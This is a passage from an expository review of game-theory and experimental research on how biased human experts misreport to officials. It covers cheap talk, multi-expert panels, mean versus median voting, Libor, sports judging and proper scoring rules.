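These results assume that the official knows the experts' biases. Karakoç (2022), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Experts and Uncertain Biases*, studies two partly informed experts who may be moderately or extremely biased, and only they know which. An official who is worried enough about extreme bias can do better by consulting one of them than both. Opposed biases aren't always better either. In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a second expert can help even if equally biased, and the decision maker prefers two experts with the same bias to two with opposite ones. So "hear both sides" is good advice under Krishna and Morgan's assumptions, but an official would have to know a lot about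 the experts to be sure those assumptions hold.

### Advice on two quantities at once

Most decisions involve more than one quantity, and Battaglini shows that this can change the result completely. He begins with the 1977 debate over the US Clean Air Act, in which environmental groups presented evidence almost entirely about health and the environment, while their opponents talked about jobs in the car industry.

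Suppose an official sets budgets for flood barriers and for evacuation. One expert wants $10 million too much for barriers but is unbiased about evacuation. The other wants $10 million too much for evacuation but is unbiased about barriers. If the official follows each expert's advice only on the budget where that expert is unbiased, both experts have good reason to be honest.

The method also works when one expert is biased on both budgets. Suppose instead that the first expert wants $10 million too much for each, while the second wants $10 million too much for barriers and is unbiased about evacuation. The official asks the second expert for the total and the first for the barrier budget, and gives the rest to evacuation.

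- If the second expert tells the truth about the total, the first can only move money between barriers and evacuation. This expert wants the same extra amount for each, so any shift away from the correct split makes things worse for them.
- If the first tells the truth about barriers, the second can only change the evacuation budget, on which they agree with the official.

Neither expert gains by lying, even if $10 million is replaced with $10 billion, as long as the two biases don't lie along the same line. Unlike the one-dimensional result, this one also holds when there is a small chance of error, because the official never has to compare two answers to the same question.

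Officials can't rely on this without checking several assumptions. The official must know the direction of each expert's bias. Each expert must know the whole truth about both budgets, apart from a rare mistake, but real experts usually have some error in every estimate. Battaglini also assumes that the state of the world can take any value, so that every pair of answers describes something possible. When quantities have limits, as probabilities do, a false answer can produce an impossible combination, such as a barrier budget larger than the total. The official then has to decide how to respond.

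The requirement that the experts' biases not lie along one line may be the hardest to meet on risk panels. If experts differ only in how cautious they are, one wants more of every kind of protection and another wants less of every kind, in the same proportions. Their biases then lie along one line, and adding a second quantity doesn't help.

### Experts who confer

Keeping experts apart to stop them from colluding can backfire when they share a bias. Wolinsky (1999), in *Eliciting Information From Multiple Experts*, finds that a decision maker may learn nothing useful from experts who can't talk to one another if their aims differ enough from the decision maker's.

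Suppose five experts each watch one instrument near a volcano. The official wants to evacuate if at least three instruments show danger, but the experts, who dislike false alarms, want to evacuate only if all five do. If the official believes their reports and evacuates on three warnings, an expert's warning changes the decision only when exactly two of the other four have given one. In that case, only three instruments show danger, which the expert considers too few. An expert whose instrument shows danger therefore does best to say nothing. All five reason this way, so the official never hears a warning, even when every instrument shows danger.

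If the experts can confer, they know when all five instruments show danger. In that case they and the official both want an evacuation, so the experts warn the official together. Wolinsky finds that the decision maker can learn even more by letting experts confer only within certain smaller groups. Members of a small group don't know what the other groups have seen, and have to choose their report assuming that it will affect the decision. A decision maker who can commit to a rule in advance can sometimes do almost as well as one who has seen all the evidence.

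Whether experts should talk before reporting therefore depends on how the official will use the reports. Two experts with the same information who both want more protection can use a meeting to coordinate their overstatements, but five experts who each have a different part of the information may need to meet before any of them will speak up.

### Yes or no

Consultations often ask people whether they agree with a proposal, even when the decision is a matter of degree. Kawamura (2008), in *Communication for Public Goods*, a working paper that he later published in 2011, offers an explanation. Each of n advisers has a target between 0 and 1, and the official wants to act on the average of the targets but can't observe them. The official knows only that each target is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. If all the advisers were honest, one with target t would expect the official to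 choose

t/n + (n − 1)/(2n).

With five advisers, one whose target is 0.7 expects an action of 0.54 and so wants to overstate, while one whose target is 0.3 expects 0.46 and wants to understate. Adding advisers reduces each one's influence and strengthens both temptations.

A yes-or-no question removes these temptations. Suppose advisers answer yes if their target is above 0.5 and no if it is below. The official counts each yes as 0.75 and each no as 0.25, the average targets of the two groups. An adviser with a target of 0.7 says yes and can't give a stronger answer. Kawamura shows that this works for any number of advisers.

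Finer scales also work in his model if the official interprets the answers correctly, but most advisers choose the extreme answers. For a five-point scale and five advisers, his formulas give these ranges.

| Answer | Targets |
|---|---|
| Much less protection | 0 to 0.472 |
| Somewhat less | 0.472 to 0.4985 |
| No change | 0.4985 to 0.5015 |
| Somewhat more | 0.5015 to 0.528 |
| Much more | 0.528 to 1 |

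On the five-point scale, about 94% of advisers would choose "much less" or "much more", although many of them want something close to the middle. The yes/no question removes 75% of the official's uncertainty about each target (measured by its variance), and the five-point scale removes 79%. Yes/no questions are slightly less informative, though the gap shrinks as the panel grows, so the case for them is that they are robust.

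Yes/no questions work better than a numerical scale if the official takes the numbers literally. When five advisers know that the official will simply average their figures, most of them report 0 or 1, and the official's average squared error is about two and a half times what it would be with a yes/no question. Rausser and colleagues dispute the broader claim that restricting reports reduces the loss of information, but the official in their volcano model always takes a mechanical average.

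A yes/no question put to a panel can also be informative when the advisers' bias would make any one of them useless alone. In Kawamura's model, the answers carry some information as long as the bias is below 1/2 − 1/(4n), where n is the number of advisers. That limit is 0.25 for one adviser, as in Sobel and Crawford's model, and 0.45 for a panel of five. Each adviser on a panel expects the other answers to keep the action near the middle of the scale. An adviser who sees little danger may find even that too high, and so say no despite wanting extra protection. If the panel is judging a rare catastrophe, its members have little reason to expect the answers to settle near the middle, so the higher limit wouldn't apply as it stands.

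### How overstatement becomes normal

Cheap talk theory doesn't explain why exaggeration takes the form of large numbers. In Crawford and Sobel's model the words are arbitrary, so the adviser could say "blue" for a medium danger if the official understood the code. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) accounts for inflated language by adding listeners who believe what they hear.

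Suppose an adviser estimates flood damage for many local councils, and wants them to prepare on average for b more than the true damage x. A share α of the councils take the report m literally. The others know how much the adviser inflates and work back to x. The average response is αm + (1 − α)x, which equals the adviser's target of x + b when

m = x + b/α.

The adviser exaggerates more when fewer councils are credulous, because the adviser has to mislead those few by more to move the average. If the adviser wants an average of $5 million of extra preparation and half the councils are credulous, the report is $10 million too high. If only a tenth are credulous, it is $50 million too high. The sophisticated councils still learn the exact truth, so all the extra preparation comes from the credulous ones.

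When some listeners expect advisers to exaggerate, an honest report leads to too little preparation on average. Suppose half the councils are credulous and an adviser honestly reports the true damage of $100 million. The credulous councils prepare for $100 million, while the others subtract the usual $10 million and prepare for $90 million. The average is $95 million, so even an unbiased adviser would have to report more than $100 million to bring the average up to the true damage.

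Kartik and colleagues find that inflated but decipherable language can also arise when a single listener might be credulous, or when lying harms the adviser and bigger lies do more harm. In the second case, the adviser exaggerates up to the point where the added harm from exaggerating slightly more would cancel out the added benefit.

All of these results need a scale with no upper limit, such as damage in dollars. On a scale with a maximum, such as a probability, which can't exceed 100%, the adviser reveals the truth only up to some point below the top. Rausser and colleagues describe a related 2010 model by Chen in which the adviser might be honest. It produces both exaggeration and scepticism, with reports bunched at the top of the scale.

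Experts may overstate even to someone who fully shares their aims. Lightle (2014), in *The Paternalistic Bias of Expert Advice*, considers a chief executive who wants to buy another company if two scores, each between 0 and 1, add up to more than 1. One team of experts knows the first score and another knows the second. Everyone wants the right decision, but because the subject is technical, the executive hears each score with some random error.

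Suppose the first team finds a score of 0.8. If the other score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the purchase is right 80% of the time. The team mainly worries that the executive will hear something lower and turn down a good purchase, so it reports more than 0.8, perhaps 1. A team with a score of 0.2 understates for the same reason. Lightle shows that this exaggeration makes everyone better off than sincere reports would, though reports that bunch at the ends of the scale make it harder for the executive to combine the two scores.

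An inflated report is therefore weak evidence of a hidden agenda. The expert may want a different decision, but may also be following the customs of the profession or trying to prevent a misunderstanding.

### The cost to honest experts

An audience that knows an expert has a motive to exaggerate may stop listening, even if the expert doesn't exaggerate. Colo and Pommey (2026) apply this idea to climate change in *Communication Failure*. In their model, countries choose how much to emit without knowing how harmful emissions are. An expert knows the harm and wants the best total outcome for all the countries. The expert sends them a public message that they can't verify.

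Each country weighs the benefit of its emissions against the harm to itself, while the expert also counts the harm to everyone else. In one of Colo and Pommey's examples with n identical countries, φ measures how badly total emissions hurt each of them. A country that knows φ emits

1 / (1 + nφ),

in suitable units, whereas the expert would like it to emit

1 / (1 + n²φ).

The two match only if the country believes the harm is n times as large as it is.

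Suppose there are ten countries, and everybody knows that φ lies between 1 and 3. Even if the expert finds that φ is only 1, the expert would like the countries to act as if it were 10, and so always prefers to send the most alarming message. The countries know this, so they learn nothing from a warning and keep emitting according to their earlier beliefs, even when φ is 3.

With two countries and a φ anywhere from 1 to 50, the expert can be credible. An expert who finds that φ is 1 wants the countries to act as if it were 2, but a severe warning would make them cut emissions far too much. That expert has a reason to report mild harm, so the countries can believe a severe warning. More generally, Colo and Pommey find that communication fails when there are many contributors, each suffers little from one more unit of emissions, and there is little uncertainty about the damage. They think climate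 change has all three features.

Colo and Pommey believe that real climate experts tell the truth as they know it, and describe them as people who "speak into the wind". The problem is what the audience thinks the experts want. In the model, nobody needs to have caught the expert exaggerating, and the suspected motive is concern for everyone's welfare, so this differs from a simple accusation of alarmism.

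The expert's values also affect credibility, and siding with the countries most exposed to damage may increase it. Colo and Pommey compare an expert who does this with one who cares about total welfare and one who sides with the least exposed countries. In their example, whenever the expert who sides with the least exposed can communicate credibly, so can the one who cares about total welfare, and whenever that expert can, so can the one who sides with the most exposed.

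The model probably overstates how completely audiences ignore experts, because it assumes that audiences can't check anything experts tell them. That assumption fits a citizen with no time to study climate science better than a government with its own scientists. It is believable that people partly discount expert advice, since Colo and Pommey cite survey and laboratory studies in which people give less credit to sources whose interests seem to differ from their own.

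### An official who prepares for the worst

The officials in these models weigh all the possibilities that a message leaves open. There seem to be few theoretical results on cheap talk with an official who prepares for the worst, but Crawford and Sobel's example is simple enough to adapt to that case.

The result depends on how the official defines the worst case. The official might choose the action whose largest possible error is smallest. If a message means that the danger lies between 0.133 and 0.467, the official then chooses the midpoint, 0.3. The original official also chose 0.3, so the same three messages work and the adviser's motive doesn't change.

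An official who fears too little protection much more than too much might instead act on the highest danger that the message allows, which here is 0.467. An adviser at a boundary aᵢ is now choosing between actions of aᵢ and aᵢ₊₁. They are indifferent when aᵢ + b lies halfway between the two, so that

aᵢ₊₁ = aᵢ + 2b.

Every range is now 2b, or 0.10, wide, which allows ten messages instead of three. The official's caution makes this adviser *more* credible. On average the official already provides 0.05 more protection than the true danger calls for, which equals the adviser's bias, so the adviser has less reason to distort.

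By contrast, an adviser who wants 0.05 *less* protection than the official also had three useful messages under the original official, but now has none. The equation would require each boundary to be lower than the one before it, which is impossible. If a message meant "the danger is at most 0.4", the official would choose protection of 0.4. An adviser who saw a danger slightly above 0.4 would prefer that to anything higher and would send the same message, so the official couldn't conclude that the danger was at most 0.4. The official therefore learns nothing and prepares for a danger of 1.

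In this example, when the official prepares for the worst, advisers who want more caution have less reason to distort their advice, and those who want less caution have more. The result assumes that the official knows the adviser's bias, that the scale has a maximum, and that each message has an agreed meaning, so it is only weak evidence about real consultations.

A cautious official who doesn't know how biased an adviser is may be afraid to discount the adviser's report. If the adviser reports a 60% chance of disaster, the official can't rule out that the report is honest, and treating it as 40% might leave people unprotected. The official therefore acts on 60%, as a credulous listener would. An adviser who believes the chance is 40% but wants the official to act on 60% then only has to report 60%.

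## Evidence from experiments and real panels

Economists have tested the theory of cheap talk on students since the mid-1990s, paying each one according to how close the outcome comes to a target the experimenter assigns. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, describe two recurring results. First, listeners learn less when the adviser's bias is larger, as the theory predicts. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* reports the same from an experiment on committees that advise a legislature. Second, advisers rarely send the vague messages of Crawford and Sobel's model. They usually add something to the true number, and listeners can often work out more from the inflated number than the model allows, which economists call *overcommunication*.

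### Numbers or words

Most of these experiments ask advisers for a number, which might itself produce the exaggeration, because an adviser who has to name one number can't easily say "fairly high". To test this, Minozzi and Woon let advisers type whatever they liked in three sessions and made them choose a number on a slider in three others. In October 2017 they recruited 74 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, and made half of them advisers and half listeners. In each of 30 rounds, the adviser saw a random whole number from −100 to 100 and sent a message to a listener, who then picked a number and earned more the closer it was to the true one. The adviser wanted the listener to pick a number 80 above the true one in the first 15 rounds and 40 above it in the last 15. Partners changed at random between rounds.

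On the 0-to-1 scale used for Crawford and Sobel's model, these biases are 0.4 and 0.2. The larger bias should make advice worthless, so the listener does best to pick zero every time. The smaller bias allows two messages, one for numbers below −80 and one for numbers above that. The table compares the average miss in the theory's best case with the averages that Minozzi and Woon's estimates imply.

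| Average distance from the truth | Bias of 80 | Bias of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best case in theory | 50 | 41 |
| Slider | 50 | 37 |
| Free text | 47 | 30 |

With the larger bias, listeners responded to slider messages by moving about 29 points away from zero on average, but ended up no closer to the truth than if they had ignored the messages. They did clearly better than the theory predicts only when the bias was moderate. Every session began with the larger bias, so practice may explain part of the improvement under the moderate one.

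Free text didn't stop advisers from exaggerating. When the true number was zero, the average slider message was about 63 with the larger bias and 58 with the smaller one. Typed messages that gave a number for the truth averaged about 46 and 29, respectively. This comparison somewhat favors text, because advisers who typed could choose when to name a number and when to stay vague. Still, numbers don't seem to cause overcommunication, since listeners' choices followed the truth more closely with text (a correlation of 0.64) than with the slider (0.47).

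Few advisers were vague, though they were free to be. About 72% of typed messages gave a specific number, 13% used loose language such as "a medium positive number", and only 4% gave a range, the kind of message the theory recommends. Another 11% said nothing relevant, for example "Rainy days are not fun." Some advisers stressed their own honesty, and listeners earned slightly more after such messages, although a dishonest adviser could have typed the same words without penalty.

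### When advisers compete

Exaggeration gets worse when two advisers compete and the listener doesn't know how biased each one is. Minozzi and Woon (2016), in *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, found that advisers in this position exaggerated more as the rounds went by, until communication broke down. The advisers knew they had to exaggerate, but they exaggerated less than would have earned them the most, and they adjusted too little to their own bias and to their opponents' past behaviour.

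One possible restraint is that people dislike lying. Minozzi and Woon (2012), in *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, build this into a model where one adviser wants a lower number than the listener and the other wants a higher one. Each adviser has a tolerance for lying, λ, which runs from 0 (never lies) to 1 (lies freely). The listener takes the midpoint of the two messages, and each adviser then does best to exaggerate by

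λ × (2 × own bias + the rival's expected exaggeration in the other direction).

The factor of 2 arises because each message has half the weight, and the last term represents counter-exaggeration. Suppose the advisers on each side have an average bias of 25 points. If everyone's λ is 0.5, the average exaggeration is 50 points. If it is 0.8, the average is 200 points, and it grows without limit as λ approaches 1. A fairly small change in how people feel about lying can therefore greatly change their messages.

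Minozzi and Woon tried to change how much players exaggerated by relabelling the game. In some sessions the players were called A, B and C. In others they were called two lobbyists and a legislator, and the instructions warned that legislators don't always know whether lobbyists gain by telling the truth. After allowing for how earlier rounds had gone, Minozzi and Woon found that the "lobbyists" at first exaggerated more in response to their biases than players with neutral labels did. The difference had disappeared by the end of the sessions, which lasted 24 to 32 rounds, because the players with neutral labels had come to exaggerate persistently too. A reluctance to lie may not last long on a panel whose members expect one another to exaggerate.

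In Krishna and Morgan's model, a second adviser helps the listener if the two advisers' biases are opposed. Minozzi and Woon (2019), in *The limited value of a second opinion*, tested this with advisers who spoke in turn, varying their number, the size of their biases and whether the biases pointed the same way. Listeners did no better with two advisers than with one, even when the biases were opposed. They learned the same amount in every version, and more than the theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon suggest that advisers inflate their numbers by a simple rule, which listeners recognise and correct for.

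This result is more encouraging than the 2016 one, and the two are probably compatible. A listener can correct for steady exaggeration, but not for exaggeration that keeps growing and depends on biases the listener can't see. Competition may also alter the commonly understood meaning of a message, as *Communication in context* (Casella, Kartik and colleagues) reports from an experiment on promises and trust.

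### Two questions and two advisers

In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested Battaglini's method for getting the whole truth from two biased advisers by asking about two quantities. Their 249 students played in groups of two advisers and a listener. The truth was a pair of directions, one on each of two circles, in whole degrees, giving 129,600 possible answers. Every direction on a circle is a valid answer, so the advisers' reports could never together imply an impossible one. The listener knew both advisers' biases and in theory could always work out the exact truth.

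The table shows the share of the available information that listeners recovered in the last five rounds. A score of 0% means they did no better than with uninformative advice, and 100% means they found the exact answer.

| The advisers' biases | Information recovered |
|---|---|
| Each adviser is unbiased on one question | 77% |
| Both are biased on both questions, by unequal amounts | 56% |
| Both are equally biased on both, in opposite directions on one question and the same direction on the other | 39% |

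In the first case, the listener only has to follow each adviser on the question where that adviser is unbiased. The listener found the exact answer in 58 of 240 attempts in this case, compared with 1 of 665 in the other two cases combined.

In the third case, suppose the right budgets are $100 million for flood barriers and $200 million for evacuation. One adviser wants $45 million less for barriers and $45 million more for evacuation, and the other wants $45 million more for both. If they ask for what they want, they recommend $55 million and $145 million for barriers, and both recommend $245 million for evacuation. The matching evacuation figures don't show how much the advisers have inflated them. But the barrier figures are $90 million apart, and half of that gap is the amount each adviser has added to the evacuation figure. Subtracting $45 million from that figure gives the right evacuation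 budget of $200 million.

Vespa and Wilson found that listeners treated the two questions as unrelated. They averaged the advice when the advisers' biases were opposed, giving more weight to the less biased adviser. When the biases pointed the same way, they often took the recommendation that looked least exaggerated and subtracted a fixed amount. Both methods are sensible if each question is considered on its own. Giving listeners 15 rounds of practice at the end instead of five made no substantial difference. The advisers mostly behaved as the theory assumes, exaggerating by roughly their own bias, though noise in their advice accounted for up to half of the lost information.

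Without help, an official who consults biased experts on several linked risks probably won't do better than these students. For the method to work, someone must work out the correction in advance or ask questions on which each expert has no bias.

### Voting by mean, trimmed mean and median

Under a fixed rule nobody has to interpret the reports, so it is easier to see whether people exploit the rule. Louis and colleagues tested their theory on 135 students at the University of Cyprus. In each of up to 80 rounds, groups of five chose a number from 1 to 100. Every member had a different target and earned 100 points minus the distance between the target and the result. For a little over 20 seconds they could see everyone's target, watch the others' votes and change their own. Each session used one of three rules, including a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest votes.

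| Rule | Average distance from the strategic prediction | Average distance from the honest result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Median | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Under the mean and the trimmed mean, most votes were at one end of the scale. Louis and colleagues modeled the results as a blend of the strategic prediction and the honest outcome, and estimated a weight of 77% on the strategic prediction. Trimming made the students only slightly more honest, and the results still moved further from the middle of the scale, as predicted. Under the median, votes resembled the students' real targets much more closely.

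These students had all the information a strategic voter would want. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had 120 participants in Karlsruhe, also in groups of five, divide 100 units of money among three projects. Participants knew only their own targets for five rounds, and everyone's for three more. Half the groups used the mean, and the other half used the median for each project, scaled so that the three amounts added up to 100.

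Of the 2,880 votes, 6% were honest under the mean and 19% under the median. Participants quickly learned to exploit the mean. If we exclude one role for which honesty was the obvious strategy, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, although participants still knew nothing about one another's targets. Over the whole experiment, 36% of votes under the mean matched the predicted strategic vote exactly, and 49% were within 10% of it. Puppe and Rollmann report similar results from an earlier experiment by Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in which groups set a single quantity by taking the mean of their votes.

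The 19% under the median is harder to explain, because honesty was part of the simplest equilibrium in 18 of the 20 roles. Most of the dishonesty seems to have been harmless to those who misreported, since about 60% of votes under the median would have been a best reply to honest colleagues. When participants knew everyone's targets, 42% of those whose vote could decide the result voted honestly, compared with 19% of the others. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had "tried to irritate the others". Puppe and Rollmann add that people also misreported in a 2014 experiment by Block with a single quantity, when honesty would have served them equally well, so the three projects can't be the whole explanation.

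The scaling step left a loophole for strategic voting. In one set of targets, a participant wanted to divide the money 20, 20 and 60. If everyone voted honestly, the medians were 10, 10 and 60, which scaling turned into 12.5, 12.5 and 75. By reporting 35, 35 and 30, this participant could have got exactly the division they wanted. Nobody in such a role found this strategy, even with full information. The loophole would matter more on a panel whose members have weeks to think and a computer to help them.

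Participants also earned more under the median, averaging about 39 units a round compared with 33 under the mean, though Puppe and Rollmann had chosen targets for which strategic play should have led to the same division under both rules. A strategy-proof rule seems to protect the panel figure better than it protects the individual reports. Even when an official uses the median, many of the individual estimates may still be false.

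### Libor and the price of a hundredth of a point

Loans and other financial contracts around the world used Libor as their reference interest rate. Each bank on the panel estimated what it would have to pay to borrow from other banks, and Libor was the average of the estimates after the top and bottom quarters were removed. A bank that received payments tied to Libor wanted the rate to be high, while a bank that made them wanted it to be low. In a financial crisis, a bank could also report a low borrowing cost to look healthy, whatever effect that had on the average.

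To see how far a bank could move the rate, suppose that 16 banks honestly estimate 3.00%, 3.01% and so on up to 3.15%, but the lowest one or the lowest three report 3.50%.

| Rule | All honest | One bank lies | Three banks lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.075% | 3.106% | 3.167% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.075% | 3.085% | 3.105% |
| Median (average of the middle two) | 3.075% | 3.085% | 3.105% |

Under the mean, a bigger lie would have moved the rate further. Under the trimmed mean, the most that one bank can move the rate is the gap between the fourth and twelfth of the other 15 estimates, ranked from lowest to highest, divided by eight. Here that is 0.01 percentage points, the same as under the median.

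Even a shift of 0.01 percentage points would gain $10 million a year for a bank with $100 billion in contracts tied to the rate. One bank can also move the rate further when honest banks disagree more. If their estimates were ten times as far apart, as they might be in a crisis, it could move the rate by up to 0.1 percentage points.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of financial regulators, has recommended trimming because it reduces each member's incentive to manipulate. Krumer and colleagues cite a study by Eisl, Jankowitsch and Subrahmanyam (2017), who calculated that Libor would have been easier to manipulate with an untrimmed mean. Krumer and colleagues point out that the study never observed banks reporting under an untrimmed rule, so the banks might have behaved differently.

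Investigators found direct evidence that some banks misreported. Traders had written to the colleagues who submitted the estimates, asking for higher or lower figures. The submissions alone would have been much weaker evidence, because a bank's true borrowing cost was partly a matter of judgment.

### Judges who favour their compatriots

Sports judges are useful to study because several of them score the same performance and everyone knows which athletes they might favour. Krumer and colleagues collected 29,383 scores for 5,305 runs in the freestyle skiing halfpipe, a long channel of snow where skiers perform jumps and tricks. Up to 2018, the final score was the mean of five judges' marks out of 100. Judges gave skiers from their own country 0.365 points more than the other judges gave for the same run. On a panel of five, that raises the final score by about 0.07 points.

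The judges exaggerated far less than people in the laboratory, most of whom chose the end of the scale when scores were averaged. Even the most visible sign of favouritism was moderate, with judges giving compatriots the panel's highest mark about 28% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. But these judges were licensed professionals who scored under their own names, and a head judge watched for marks that were out of line.

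After the sport added a sixth judge and began dropping the highest and lowest marks, the favouritism fell to 0.125 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This is limited evidence for trimming, because the fall of 0.24 points has a standard error of 0.17 and could be due to chance. In women's finals the favouritism hardly changed, from 0.48 to 0.47 points. About a year after trimming began, the sport also introduced a computer system that flags outlying marks, though marks for the same run didn't become more alike afterwards. Krumer and colleagues calculate that the extra judge alone could explain a reduction of at most 20%.

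*Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (Zitzewitz, 2006) found national bias in figure skating and ski jumping, although both sports used trimming. In ski jumping, the other judges tended to offset a colleague's favouritism, much as Rausser and colleagues' counter-exaggerating experts do. In figure skating, they traded votes and formed blocs, which made the bias worse.

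Zitzewitz links this to who chose the judges. The international ski federation chose the Olympic ski judges and tended to pass over biased ones, while national federations chose the skating judges and tended to favour biased ones. He also found more bias where scoring was more subjective, as in ice dancing. Both findings suggest that a risk panel whose members represent ministries or companies would be prone to bias, since estimates of unprecedented risks are highly subjective.

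### Scientists who understate

The climate scientists whom Brysse and colleagues studied seem to understate changes rather than exaggerate them. The researchers reviewed comparisons between earlier projections and later observations, mainly for the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. They found that the reports had underestimated some important changes, and that overestimates were less common. They think the profession's norm of restraint leads scientists to ask for stronger evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one.

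The IPCC's 2007 report illustrates how an assessment's estimates can be biased low without anyone lying. It projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the last decade of the 21st century. The range left out the full effects of faster ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because the published research gave no basis for estimating them. The IPCC disclosed this omission, but a planner who copied only the range would have missed the warning. Scientists can reasonably leave out what nobody can yet quantify, but doing so produces low estimates when most of the unquantified processes would make things worse.

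The direction of the error is better established than its cause. IPCC authors rely on many of the same models and papers, so several underestimates may come from one shared mistake. Comparing the projections with later observations also can't show what the scientists privately believed at the time. The comparisons do count against the idea that experts who worry about a danger will always overstate it. Many climate scientists cared about the issue and wanted to move their audience, and critics expect alarmism under those conditions.

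### From the laboratory to risks that nobody can test

People can learn to exaggerate without being told the correct answer. Puppe and Rollmann's participants saw only the group's decision and their own earnings, and within five rounds almost none of them reported honestly when the decision was the mean of their reports. Members of a panel that estimates the risk of a rare catastrophe over several rounds have much the same information. They know what figure they want, and they can see whether their last report moved the panel towards it.

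In the experiments by Minozzi and Woon and by Vespa and Wilson, the listener saw the true answer after every round and could work out how much the advisers had inflated it. An official who asks about a once-in-a-thousand-years eruption never gets that feedback. Overcommunication, the most reassuring laboratory result, is therefore among the least likely to carry over to such risks. The advisers in these experiments also knew the exact truth, and in most cases the listener knew their bias. Outside the laboratory, experts are uncertain about the risk, and officials often don't know how the experts are biased.

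The amount of exaggeration in the laboratory probably doesn't carry over to real panels either. Students who vote anonymously for a few euros have no professional reputation to protect, and the experimenter assigns their preferences. Experts on a risk panel have more in common with the ski judges, who biased their marks only slightly. But a ski judge who adds ten points stands out, because honest judges usually agree to within two or three. An expert who doubles a risk estimate wouldn't stand out on a panel where honest estimates of the same risk range from 1% to 40%.

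Small distortions would be just as hard to find. The ski judges' favouritism was about a sixth of the normal spread between marks for the same run. Detecting a bias of that relative size four times out of five takes about 300 reports from people who share it, even if their errors are independent and the honest average is known. Krumer and colleagues had well over a thousand such scores from the years before trimming. A typical risk panel has a few dozen members, who may answer each question only once or twice.

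## Ways to reduce misreporting and what each one costs

An organiser can rarely catch experts who misreport, so most remedies try to give them a reason to be honest. Using the median as the panel figure removes the reason to exaggerate for experts who want to move that figure. But they still report the figure they want the panel to reach, which may differ from what they believe, so an official who wants to know their beliefs needs another remedy.

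### Paying for accuracy

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which experts expect to earn the most by reporting what they truly believe. A common one is the quadratic or Brier score. Suppose an official pays

$1,000 × [1 − (x − r)²],

where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows what an expert who believes 10% can expect.

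| Report | Payment if it happens | Payment if it doesn't | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 10% | $190 | $990 | $910 |
| 40% | $640 | $840 | $820 |

An expert who believes p but reports r earns $1,000 × (r − p)² less on average than by reporting honestly, so large lies cost much more than small ones. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that honesty is still the best strategy when the official probably won't check the answer, as long as there is some chance of a check. For example, an official could ask whether ten studies would hold up if repeated, and then repeat only one. This assumes that experts care about their average earnings and not about risk.

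A prize for the best score removes the incentive to report honestly. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, criticise tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus that pay only the top few places. Forecasters can improve their chances of winning by distorting their probabilities, and they have a reason to withhold useful information. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that with two forecasters and a single event, both report either zero or 100% in equilibrium. The incentive to report extreme probabilities grows as more forecasters enter. Paying each expert for their own score avoids this, though it can't stop experts from competing for public attention.

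### Offsetting the expert's stake in the decision

Scoring rules also fail when an expert cares about the decision. In an example from *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011), a mayor asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain before choosing between the town park and a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor books the hall if the chance of rain is at least 40%, and the forecaster values that booking at $40. Under the quadratic score above, a forecaster who believes 30% loses $10 on average by reporting 40%, but gains the $40. The forecaster benefits from lying for any belief between 20% and 40%. Multiplying the payments by 100 would narrow that range to between 38% and 40%, but the forecast could then cost the mayor up to $100,000.

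Boutilier's *compensation rule* is cheaper. It has three steps.

1. The mayor works out what each decision is worth to the forecaster in each kind of weather. Here the hall is worth $40, rain or shine, and the park is worth nothing.
2. The forecaster reports a probability, and the mayor chooses the venue as before.
3. After the ceremony, the mayor calculates the quadratic score and subtracts the value of her decision to the forecaster. She deducts $40 if she booked the hall and nothing if she chose the park.

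The deduction cancels the forecaster's gain from the hall. Whichever venue the mayor picks, the forecaster is left with only the score, and so does best by reporting honestly. Boutilier proves that every payment scheme that makes honesty best for such an expert is a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision taken.

The mayor doesn't have to reveal her 40% threshold in advance, as long as she announces the score, promises to make the deduction and lets the forecaster see which venue she chose. Secrecy without the deduction helps less, because a forecaster who can guess roughly where the threshold lies may still gain by lying.

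Step 1 is the hard part. If the mayor thinks the booking is worth $30 to the forecaster when it is really worth $40, the forecaster still gains by reporting 40% when their true estimate is between 30% and 40%. If she thinks it is worth $50, the forecaster understates estimates between 40% and 50%. Boutilier shows that if she can place each benefit within a range of width δ, and always uses the same point in the range, such as the midpoint, no lie gains the expert more than δ. The remaining lies do limited harm because they occur near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the venues.

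An expert may also refuse to take part. To ensure that every expert would rather report than stay silent, the official may have to offer as much as the largest difference the decision could make to the expert. That is $40 for the weather forecaster, but it could be $50 million for a chemical plant owner facing a new safety rule. The total grows in proportion to the number of experts. Boutilier therefore advises officials to choose experts who have little at stake or who want the same things as the official. This could exclude the people who know a technology best, since many of them work for the companies that sell it.

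Compensation works for experts who want a different decision, if money can make up for not getting it. It helps less when experts sincerely disagree. An expert who shares the official's aims needs no compensation to report honestly when advising alone, but on a panel that takes the mean of its members' estimates, the same expert still has a reason to exaggerate to offset colleagues who seem mistaken.

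### When there is no outcome to pay on

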